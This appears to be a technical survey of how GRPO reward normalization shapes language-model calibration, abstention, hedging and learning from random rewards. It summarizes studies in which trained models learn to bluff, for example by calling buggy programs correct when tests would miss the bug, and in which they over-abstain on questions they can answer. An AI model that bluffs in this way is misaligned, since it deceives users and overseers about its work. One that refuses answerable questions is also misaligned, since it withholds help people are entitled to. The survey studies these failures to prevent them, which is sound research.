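In the synthetic experiment, GRPO ended at 1 percent for every category with a true rate below one half and at 99 percent for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, the gap between its 99 percent confidence and its 75.1 percent accuracy. Accuracy does not reveal this overconfidence because it depends only on which side of 50 percent each forecast falls. The forecasts also lost information about which events were likelier. When an event that occurred is compared with one that did not, the chance that the first had the higher forecast fell from 0.82 to 0.75, counting ties as half.

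Clipping did not cause the overconfidence. The results on synthetic data barely changed when Bereket and Leskovec made ten updates per batch instead of one, even with a very tight clipping limit.

The gene result has two limitations. Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint where the other three methods scored best on validation data. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall well before that point, so an earlier GRPO checkpoint would probably look less overconfident. They also balanced the data so that half the cases were strong effects. Strong effects are rare in reality, and the other models are calibrated only for the balanced mixture.

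### Why larger groups do not remove the error

Training on single outcomes is very noisy. When p is 70 percent, three groups in ten push the forecast down. But training with RLOO, or with GRPO without standard-deviation normalization, produced calibrated forecasts from equally small groups and equally random outcomes, so noise cannot explain standard GRPO's overconfidence.

The formula with σ₁ and σ₀ becomes more exact as groups grow. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages with 1,000 forecasts per group and a true probability of 70 percent. When the forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the divided advantages were close to the true ones. When the forecasts clustered around the truth, dividing inflated the advantages of bolder forecasts, and the inflation was greater when the forecasts clustered near 100 percent.

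Training with groups of two rewards overconfidence from the start. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rewards, dividing by their standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between them. This is harmless when rewards are 0 or 1. With forecasts, the higher of the two gains 1 if the event occurs and loses 1 if it does not. For an event with a 70 percent chance, the highest forecast therefore earns the most on average, however widely the forecasts are spread. A large group can delay the drift toward overconfidence until the forecasts begin to cluster, but cannot prevent it.

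Unlike adding more responses, averaging the reward over many repeats of the same experiment would help, because the divisor would then hardly depend on chance and would rescale all forecasts for a question alike. Few datasets contain such repeats, so leaving out the division is the simpler remedy.

### A replication with news forecasts

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched news archives and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, many with more than two possible outcomes. Each group had 16 responses.

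They extend the derivation to any number of outcomes. In very large groups, the division multiplies each outcome's weight by 1/σ, where σ is the spread of the rewards if that outcome occurs. This sharpens a forecast when the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads. With more than two outcomes, however, the division does not always cause overconfidence. It can also flatten a forecast, for example when the responses agree closely about an unlikely outcome but disagree about the likely ones.

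In their experiments it did make them overconfident. The table gives the Brier score, for which lower is better, after 39 training steps.

| Training reward | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training with the division appears to have made the forecasts worse. About half of the gap in the first row comes from the 121 answers out of 3,188 that were unusable and received the worst possible score. In the second row, unusable answers were rare in both runs, and almost all of the gap comes from worse probabilities. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were usable in both runs, removing the division still improved the scores significantly, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

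### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model can also be uncertain about whether its own answer to a mathematics or trivia question is right. An ordinary 0/1 reward doesn't encourage it to report that uncertainty honestly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The model answered 63.0 percent of the questions correctly but nearly always claimed to be almost certain, which gave it a calibration error of 0.37.

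The division cannot explain this overconfidence, because Damani and colleagues trained without it. The untrained model had an even higher calibration error, 0.53, because it was also overconfident and answered far fewer questions correctly. On six other datasets, where training barely changed accuracy, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar change when GRPO trained Qwen3-8B on correctness alone. Average confidence on AIME problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem by making the advantage depend on the model's uncertainty.

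Damani and colleagues instead had the model state a confidence q after its answer and added a Brier term to the reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability s of being correct and the model reports s as its confidence, the expected reward is s², so answers that are more likely to be correct earn more on average. The logarithmic score lacks this property. A wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, while an answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct, reported with 50 percent confidence, would earn −0.19 on average. In a small prediction game, a model trained with the logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. The same reward did not cause this behavior on HotpotQA.

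With the Brier version and groups of 32, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy was 62.1 percent. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On the six other datasets, the error was 0.21, much lower than 0.46 but still large.

Other work on confidence rewards keeps the division, including the training method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The formulas suggest that this can magnify tiny differences in reward. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, with four stating 90 percent confidence and four stating 95. Their rewards are 0.990 and 0.9975, but the division turns them into advantages of −1 and +1, as large as those for wrong and right answers in an evenly split group. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the divisor mostly reflects differences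 in correctness, so the push toward lower confidence stays small.

Larger groups should help here, unlike in forecasting. If the model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, 43 percent of groups of eight contain only correct answers, compared with 0.1 percent of groups of 64.

### Outcome-conditioned baselines

Even without the division, a single advantage for the whole response combines credit for the answer with credit for the confidence report, so a response that gives a wrong answer and sensibly reports low confidence can lose credit for both. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution and the confidence report separate advantages. For the confidence report, it uses an outcome-conditioned baseline, which compares correct responses only with other correct ones and wrong responses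 only with other wrong ones.

For example, a group might have four correct answers, all with a stated confidence of 80 percent, and four wrong answers, three at 80 percent and one at 50. Measured against the group mean, the correct answers get +0.25 for their confidence, and the wrong answer at 50 percent gets only +0.04. With the outcome-conditioned baseline, the correct answers get 0, the wrong answer at 50 percent gets +0.29, and the other wrong answers get −0.10 each. The group mean gives the right credit on average, but the credit for each report is much noisier.

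Pavlenko and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, all without the division. The table shows accuracy and calibration error on MATH-500.

| Model | Damani and colleagues' reward | Separate advantages, group mean | Separate advantages, outcome-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct | 68.7%, 0.059 | 66.4%, 0.069 | 67.9%, 0.030 |
| 7B Base | 75.0%, 0.043 | 72.7%, 0.020 | 75.1%, 0.032 |
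| 7B Instruct | 78.6%, 0.031 | 76.6%, 0.032 | 77.3%, 0.040 |

No method gives the best calibration on all three models, and the group mean is the least dependable. On GSM8K, the 7B Instruct model had a calibration error of 0.125 when trained with the group mean and 0.032 when trained with either of the other two methods.

Splitting the group also leaves fewer responses in each comparison. Pavlenko and colleagues treat this mainly as a source of noise, but it also causes a persistent error. If only one response in a group is wrong, its own reward is its baseline, so its advantage is zero however confident it was. In general, including a response's own reward in the baseline makes n responses count as n − 1. This was harmless when it shrank every advantage equally, but after the split the smaller side loses a larger share of its weight.

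Suppose the model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time and cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. The confidence that earns the most credit is 96 percent in groups of 8, 93 percent in groups of 32 and 91 percent in groups of 64. Comparing each correct response with the mean of the other correct ones, and each wrong response with the mean of the other wrong ones, would remove most of this bias. However, if a group had only one wrong response, there would be nothing to compare it with.

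Pavlenko and colleagues compared groups of 32 and 64 responses for the 7B Base model, each with 2,048 responses per batch. With the larger groups, calibration error fell from 0.04 to 0.02 on GSM8K, where accuracy is close to 90 percent. It fell from 0.13 to 0.12 on AIME problems and stayed near 0.03 on MATH-500. The GSM8K result fits the calculated bias, but the standard errors they report for their main results reflect only sampling at evaluation, not variation between training runs. Accuracy on GSM8K also dropped from 89.7 to 88.4 percent, which they attribute to each batch holding half as many different problems.

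## Hedging, abstaining and bluffing

An uncertain model can state a probability, abstain by saying "I don't know", or hedge by giving several candidate answers. It can also bluff, which here means choosing a verdict that earns a reward without being checked. For example, a model that calls a buggy program correct earns a reward whenever the tests miss the bug.

### Why a 0/1 reward removes abstention

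A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group abstain and the eighth guesses correctly. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Abstentions can therefore get a negative advantage but never a positive one.

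On multiple-choice questions, failed guesses offset lucky ones because the alternative, reasoning, sometimes succeeds. Abstaining never succeeds, so a wrong answer is penalized no more than an abstention. In a group with four abstentions, three wrong answers and one right one, the four answers have a total advantage of 1.51 and the abstentions a total of −1.51. This effect does not average out over many updates, and larger groups do not reverse it.

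In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a 0/1 reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5 percent of the test questions before training and on none afterward. Its correct answers rose from 23.0 to 37.0 percent, and its wrong answers from 44.5 to 63.0 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, which had abstained on only 6 percent, also stopped abstaining, but its accuracy improved enough that its wrong answers fell from 55.3 to 43.7 percent.

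### When a safe answer pays

Suppose instead that a safe answer always receives a reward of b, while an attempt succeeds with probability p and receives r if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The calculation is the same whether the safe answer is an honest "I don't know" or a bluff.

Take a group with m attempts and G − m safe answers. The earlier formula for the push between two behaviors still applies, with average rewards in place of acceptance rates. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected push toward attempting is

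(m(G − m)/G) × (pr − b)

Attempts gain on average when pr > b, in every group that contains both behaviors and at every group size.

This agrees with Chow's rule, a 1970 result about when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives r = 1 + λ and b = λ. Answering then gains when

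p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 9, it should answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

### With two responses, only rank counts

In groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation breaks this rule because it keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as it does with forecasts. The table shows a pair with one attempt and one abstention, where λ = 9 and the attempt has a 60 percent chance of success.

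| Outcome | Probability | Advantage of the attempt, undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | 60% | +0.5 | +1 |
| Attempt fails | 40% | −4.5 | −1 |
| Average | | −1.5 | +0.2 |

In general, the average divided advantage is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. For any payoffs with r > b > 0, attempts gain on average when p is above one half. Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 1 to 9 would therefore leave the updates unchanged.

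In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derived this property in a more general form. They studied preference aggregation, or how training combines the reward's ranking of answers with the reference model's preferences, which the KL penalty preserves. For groups of two, the reward part of GRPO's objective is the probability that a response beats another sampled response, minus the probability that it loses. Methods that train on people's choices between two responses use the same quantity.

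They also solved for the mix of two answers at which training stops changing the model. Let γ be the probability that answer A beats answer B minus the probability that it loses, β the strength of the KL penalty, and π₀ the reference model's probability of A. For positive γ, the final probability of A is

½ × (1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ)π₀))

In the example above, attempting has γ = 0.2. If the reference model attempts half the time and β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the trained model attempts 91 percent of the time, even though it should abstain under the intended payoffs.

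For a single question, very large groups restore the rule pr > b. The advantage then depends on the difference in expected reward, divided by the same number for every response.

### The same distortion in larger groups

Groups of ordinary size still lose information about payoffs when one of the two behaviors is rare. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that seldom answers. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ, so the threshold for answering is again one half.

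With λ = 4.5, the intended threshold is 82 percent. On a question with a success rate between 50 and 82 percent, training pushes the model to answer more when answers are rare and less when they are common. Che and colleagues calculate that the answer rate settles on the order of 1/G. Group size therefore affects how often the model abstains on these questions more than the penalty does.

They tested this by training a small component that decides whether Qwen2.5-1.5B answers, keeping the rest of the model fixed. When answers were rare, the push was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. The answer rate at which the behavior changed was 3.79 times as high with groups of 64 as with groups of 256, close to the predicted 4.

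Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, did a similar calculation for a model whose attempts succeed 77 percent of the time on average. They measured its success rate on each training question and computed the average push in groups of eight. Without the division, attempts start to gain when pr/b is about 1, as the rule predicts. With the division, they start to gain when r = b, or pr/b = 0.77.

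The rank rule for pairs gives the same threshold, because 77 percent is more than half. The cause is similar in groups of eight. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards take only the values r and b, and the division removes the size of the difference. Even when r is only slightly above b, these groups count as much as groups whose attempts earned far more.

The division would therefore discourage bluffing in this case, because it favors attempts even where bluffing has the higher average reward. When the safe answer is "I don't know", the same distortion encourages answers that the penalty was meant to prevent. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train any model with the division, so their calculation for groups of eight is untested.

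### Three tasks with an unchecked verdict

Bottman and Oblomkov used groups of eight in their experiments and subtracted the group mean without dividing. Their main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and if-then rules. The model must decide whether a given statement follows from the facts. If it answers "derivable", it should supply a proof, and the answer earns 1 if the proof is valid and b otherwise. Answering "derivable" is a bluff when the statement does not follow. The honest answer is then "underivable", with a list of everything that does follow, which earns r if the checker accepts the list and nothing otherwise.

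In a second task, the model judges short Python functions, half of which contain a bug. Answering "correct" always earns b, and answering "buggy" earns r if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. The reward deliberately omits the tests that would expose the bugs, so each buggy function represents one whose bug a real test suite would miss. The third task is grade-school mathematics, where the safe answer is "I don't know".

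They measured p before reinforcement learning and then trained models at different values of pr/b. A run survived if at least 60 percent of its final verdicts were honest where bluffing was possible, and collapsed if at most 20 percent were. In the mathematics task, this measure is the share of problems the model answers. The table shows the nearest ratios at which all runs with the checker collapsed or all survived. "Sharpened" models had extra training with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists.

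| Starting model | p | All runs collapse at pr/b | All runs survive at pr/b | Runs at each ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2, 4 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1, 1 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1, 2 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 | –, 3 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1, 1 |
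| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1, 1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2, 1 |

No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, so the simple rule works well in that range. It is less accurate below 1, where some runs survived. The evidence is also thin, since most ratios in the table rest on a single run, the models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and no run lasted longer than 200 steps. The wide gap for the code models also leaves their threshold uncertain.

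In the mathematics task, the rule gives a threshold penalty of 2.34 for a wrong answer. With a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1 to 3 percent of problems. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99 percent, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, where answering initially earns less reward on average than abstaining, the model still answered 94 percent of problems. Its accuracy had risen past 75 percent, the point at which answering starts to earn more than abstaining.

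### A checker against a lottery

That run survived because p changed during training. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that gives each attempt a reward of r with a fixed probability, equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the attempt is valid. The checker and the lottery therefore give the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gives more reward to better attempts.

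| Datalog task | pr/b | Honest verdicts at the end, checker | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level proofs | 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| Two-level proofs | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% (one run) |
| Three-level proofs | 0.92 | 20–47% (three runs) | 0–0.2% (three runs) |

Below the threshold, bluffing gains credit at first, so attempts become rarer. Under the checker, the remaining attempts also improve, and the "race" in the title is between these two changes. If the current success rate lifts pr/b above 1 while attempts are still common, honesty recovers. If attempts disappear first, nearly all groups contain only bluffs and give no learning signal, so the collapse appears permanent.

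At a ratio of 0.95, the four checked runs fell to between 6 and 48 percent honest before recovering. By the end, their attempts succeeded about 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. About 1 point of this gain came from attempting easier questions, and the rest was real improvement. Under the lottery, the success rate stayed near 77 percent wherever attempts remained common enough to measure it well.

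Chance matters most near the threshold, where early luck can decide how a run ends. The two checked runs at 0.93 were about equally honest for the first 30 steps, and the one that later recovered fell further than the other before it did. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of the race whose only noise came from sampling each batch, and fitted it to runs at other ratios. The simulation put a run's chance of surviving 100 steps at 0.93 between 15 and 59 percent, depending on how it modeled the optimizer. Before the three-level runs at 0.92, they recorded predictions that each checked run had a 4 to 13 percent chance of surviving and that each lottery run was certain to collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, and all three lottery runs collapsed.

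### Why honest runs dip first

Runs just above the threshold first become less honest, although they should become more honest from the start. This happens because learning to call correct programs correct also makes the model more likely to bluff by calling buggy programs correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov include this effect in their condition for an update to increase honesty:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b)

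Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward questions on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how undecided the model is on questions where bluffing is possible, and W_o measures the same for the other questions. On those other questions, the right verdict earns c more reward than the wrong one. The quantity s measures how strongly an update on the other questions changes the verdict on questions where bluffing is possible. If s were 0, the two kinds of question would not affect each other. The measured values of s were between 0.89 and 1.03, so an update moved the verdict on both kinds almost equally.

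As the model settles on the right verdict for the other questions, W_o shrinks and κ falls toward zero, so only the simple rule remains. On the two-level Datalog task, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99 percent honest to between 84 and 94 percent, then recovered to between 94 and 98 percent.

The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder's detection of buggy programs fell from 66 percent to zero, then recovered to only 39 percent by step 100. When the researchers removed correct programs from the training data, the dip disappeared, and detection after ten steps was 92 percent instead of 26 percent. But by step 30, the model trained this way called every correct program buggy.

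The same coupling limits how much a developer should reward the honest verdict. Above a certain ratio, the push toward "buggy" on buggy programs overwhelms the push toward "correct" on correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements taken before training to predict a ceiling of about 2.2 for both code models. At a ratio of 2, the models still recognized 79 and 78 percent of correct programs, compared with 80 and 74 percent before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognized only 45 and 52 percent. Each result comes from one run, but both models changed in the predicted way.

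### Paying generously, then cutting

The checker improves attempts and the early dip fades, so a lower payoff may be enough later in training. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose starting with a generous reward for valid attempts and cutting it once the model's current success rate gives a ratio above 1.

They trained the two-level Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 77 to 87 percent. They then cut the payoff to a level that gave the original model a ratio of 0.95 but gave the improved model 1.06. The model stayed between 89 and 99 percent honest for another 100 steps, avoiding the deep fall seen in runs that started at this payoff. When the lottery replaced the checker during the first 100 steps, the success rate did not improve, and the model fell to 29 percent honest after the cut before recovering to 83 percent.

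On the three-level task, sharpening served as the generous phase. Three runs from the sharpened model ended 78 to 82 percent honest, at a payoff that left the original model 20 to 47 percent honest. The runs from the sharpened model had 200 extra training steps, so the comparison shows that the preparation helped, but not that this schedule is better for the same amount of training. All three runs also started from the same sharpened model.

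### What collapsed models still represent

A model that gives the wrong verdict might have lost the ability to tell derivable statements from underivable ones. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the two kinds of statement using the model's internal activity. They trained the probe on the model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models from the two-level task.

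These models labeled almost every statement derivable. Yet in comparisons between a derivable statement and an underivable one, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92 to 99 percent of the time. The scores of underivable statements had shifted, so the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55 to 98 percent of them.

On the three-level task, where the probe was less accurate to begin with, it still ranked 90 to 95 percent of such pairs correctly in collapsed models. The collapsed models therefore contain the information needed for the honest verdict, which supports calling their behavior bluffing, although the probe cannot show whether they use it when they answer.

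### Rewards that pay for abstention

The most common reward for abstention gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let the model consult retrieved documents. The paper also tested higher and lower rewards for abstaining. In the first row of the table, the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer.

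| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

A reward of 0 for abstaining halved the share of wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about four points. The model also abstained more as this reward rose, so the size of the reward still mattered even though training divided by the standard deviation. These groups could contain three different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation does not reduce the rewards to a ranking when a group has more than two responses.

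This setup cannot reveal the distortion that Che and colleagues describe, because with a penalty of 1 the intended threshold is one half, the same as the division produces when answers are rare.

The same reward worked less well in Gao and colleagues' experiments on Natural Questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
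| 0/1 reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

After training with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, Qwen2.5-7B, which knew fewer of the answers, abstained on 83 percent of the questions and answered only 11.9 percent correctly. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. They trace it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where training always reinforces abstaining. Early in training, these groups outnumber the other groups that affect abstaining.

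The number of these groups is not evidence that training is biased, because groups with correct answers have the opposite effect. On a question that the model answers correctly 10 percent of the time, abstaining is the right choice under this reward. The harm comes when the model also starts to abstain on questions it can answer.

Che and colleagues demonstrated this spread by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy questions, which it usually answered correctly, and hard ones, which it usually got wrong, without dividing by the standard deviation. Within ten steps, its median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones.

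The KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. Once a model almost never answers, the reward and the penalty both have almost no effect on whether it answers. A 7-billion-parameter model started answering again, but only after more than 6,000 steps, and the researchers trained it only once.

### Methods that avoid the trap

In KARL, abstaining earns −1 if at least one response in the group is correct and +1 otherwise. The first stage of training uses the plain 0/1 reward for part of the data, so that the model improves its answers before it learns when to abstain.

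Under this rule, whether the model counts as knowing an answer depends partly on group size. In a group of eight with one abstention and seven answers, the rule favors abstaining on average if each answer has less than about a 22 percent chance of being right. In a group of 16 with one abstention, the threshold is about 14 percent. The threshold also changes as the model learns. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one answer, it is 50 percent. The more a model abstains on a question, the more the rule favors abstaining. Averaging over more updates does not remove either effect.

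*TIAR* (2026) instead adjusts the credit for abstaining in proportion to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the model's estimated success rate on the question. Abstaining therefore gains the most credit on questions the model rarely answers correctly. A small sample makes p̂ noisy, but the adjustment is linear in p̂, so errors cancel on average if the estimate is unbiased. They do not cancel this way under a yes-or-no test for a correct answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that the UCPO method replaces the usual advantages with estimates that account for uncertainty.

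In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in a maze, where a small network could try to reach a goal worth 1 or retreat to a safe square worth c. With c = 0.4, both GRPO and leave-one-out training soon produced a network that always retreated. With c = 0.1, the network trained with leave-one-out almost never retreated. Useful behavior appeared only in a narrow range, when the safe square was worth less than the network's success rate, as the rule pr > b predicts.

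Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of avoiding an error)

The logarithms give rare successes much more weight. Suppose c is 0.4 and a group of eight contains one success, three errors and four retreats. Under the ordinary reward, attempts average 0.25 and retreats earn 0.4, so training makes retreating more likely. Under GracefulRL, the success has a weight of 0.68, each retreat 0.08 and each error 0. Attempts then average 0.17, more than a retreat, so training makes attempting more likely. This works only if the group contains a success, which may be why larger groups improved the results, particularly at high values of c.

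Arora and colleagues also trained language models on mathematics, with an instruction in each prompt about how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent. The share of correct answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower than after training with a 0/1 reward.

Che and colleagues instead recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then letting it abstain only in use, when that confidence is too low. With their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47 to about 80 percent, and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. However, Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more correct answers and fewer errors than a similar method that combined Damani and colleagues' confidence reward with a cutoff. The two studies used different tasks, and Che and colleagues read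 the confidence from the model's internal activity instead of its text, so their results don't show which approach is better.

### Giving several answers

Whether training rewards hedging depends mainly on how the checker treats a list of answers. Suppose that, over many similar questions, a model's first choice is right 40 percent of the time and its second choice 30 percent. If the checker accepts any response that contains the right answer, listing both succeeds 70 percent of the time. Training then favors lists, and sampling more responses makes it do so more reliably. If the checker rejects every list, as in Mehta and Chen's chart-reading tasks, a list gets no reward, just like abstaining under a 0/1 reward, so training never favors it.

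Partial credit falls between these extremes. Suppose a list that contains the right answer earns v, while a correct single answer earns 1. Without the division, listing gains when 0.7v is greater than 0.4, which means v is above about 0.57.

With the division, every v strictly between 0 and 1 has the same effect. Lists earn v if either choice is right, while single answers earn 1 if the first choice is right and 0 if the second is. Each group then contains only two reward values, and the division removes the size of the difference between them. Single answers earn more on 40 percent of questions and lists on 30 percent, so training favors single answers even when v is 0.99. This holds at any group size if all the single answers in the group give the first choice. When v is 1, lists tie with single answers if the first choice is right and earn more if the second is, so training switches to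 favoring lists.

These are predictions from the formulas, and the abstention experiments do not test them. Gao, Wei and their colleagues sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, so their results do not show how often a model listed several answers. The risk is probably greater when another language model grades the responses, because it may give credit to vague or hedged text. Che and colleagues calculate that the incentive to report honest confidence weakens in proportion to how often a judge gives such credit, and they limit their conclusions to grading by a program.

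## Random rewards, faulty checkers and superficial features

If a judge model consistently gives credit for vague text, training can reinforce vague writing. Random mistakes don't consistently favor any kind of response. In the extreme case, a program sets the reward by coin flip, regardless of the response. In 2025, researchers found that some models improve even when trained this way.

### Coin-flip rewards

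Suppose a program accepts each response with probability one half, whatever its content. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and each response has the same chance of receiving any of them, so every response has an expected advantage of zero. This holds for any group size and acceptance probability, whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. When the probability is one half, the advantages are also symmetric around zero, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. The random reward here applies to every response, unlike the lottery in the honesty experiments.

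Coin-flip rewards produce individual updates as large as those on a prompt the model solves half the time, but in random directions. With groups of eight, 99 percent of groups contain both rewards, and the average advantage has a magnitude of 0.93. Much of the random movement cancels within a batch, and the rest makes the model drift.

### Why some models improved anyway

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised accuracy by 16.4 points, and rewarding a match with a wrong answer raised it by 24.6.

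Shao and colleagues report that other models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing, and they warn against testing new methods on Qwen alone. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who survey 58 studies of checker errors in *Checking the Checkers*, report that the gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025.

Shao and colleagues suspect that training brings out reasoning the model learned in pretraining, and they propose clipping as the mechanism. Because clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, likely tokens could gain probability relative to unlikely ones over many random updates. This would favor Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of code.

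Chen and colleagues dispute this. They derive an upper bound on clipping's contribution and conclude that the contribution is too small to act as a learning signal. In their account, clipping lowers the model's entropy, making its outputs less varied, but lower entropy alone does not improve accuracy. They also report gains on Llama and QwQ models, which they attribute to the models' existing accuracy, because random rewards go to fewer wrong responses when a model is usually right. This reasoning seems to explain small losses better than gains, because right and wrong responses have the same expected advantage.

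Data contamination is another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, showed models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8 percent. On a newer benchmark that Qwen could not have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Part of the improvement may also come from a weak starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat gains of this kind. Chen and colleagues report that in experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025), random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes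 made it worse.

### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random rewards to measure what a model can almost do. They prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the model and its prompts. They then train versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test answers can't fully explain any improvement.

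| Stage of OLMo-2-7B | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | not stated | 26.8 points |

Mid-training is a later phase with more curated and task-focused data. Most of the 26.8-point average gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve mid-training versions, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

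In another experiment, the last pretraining version and the first mid-training version learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards. On responses written by the pretraining version, the pretraining version gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training version gained 4.5. On responses written by the mid-training version, their mean gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Because both versions received the same rewards, luck in the rewards cannot explain the difference between them. Mao and colleagues conclude that Chen and colleagues' account, which depends on how accurate the sampled responses are, is incomplete.

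The prompt matters too. When random tokens replaced the questions but the instruction to solve a math problem remained, one version rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

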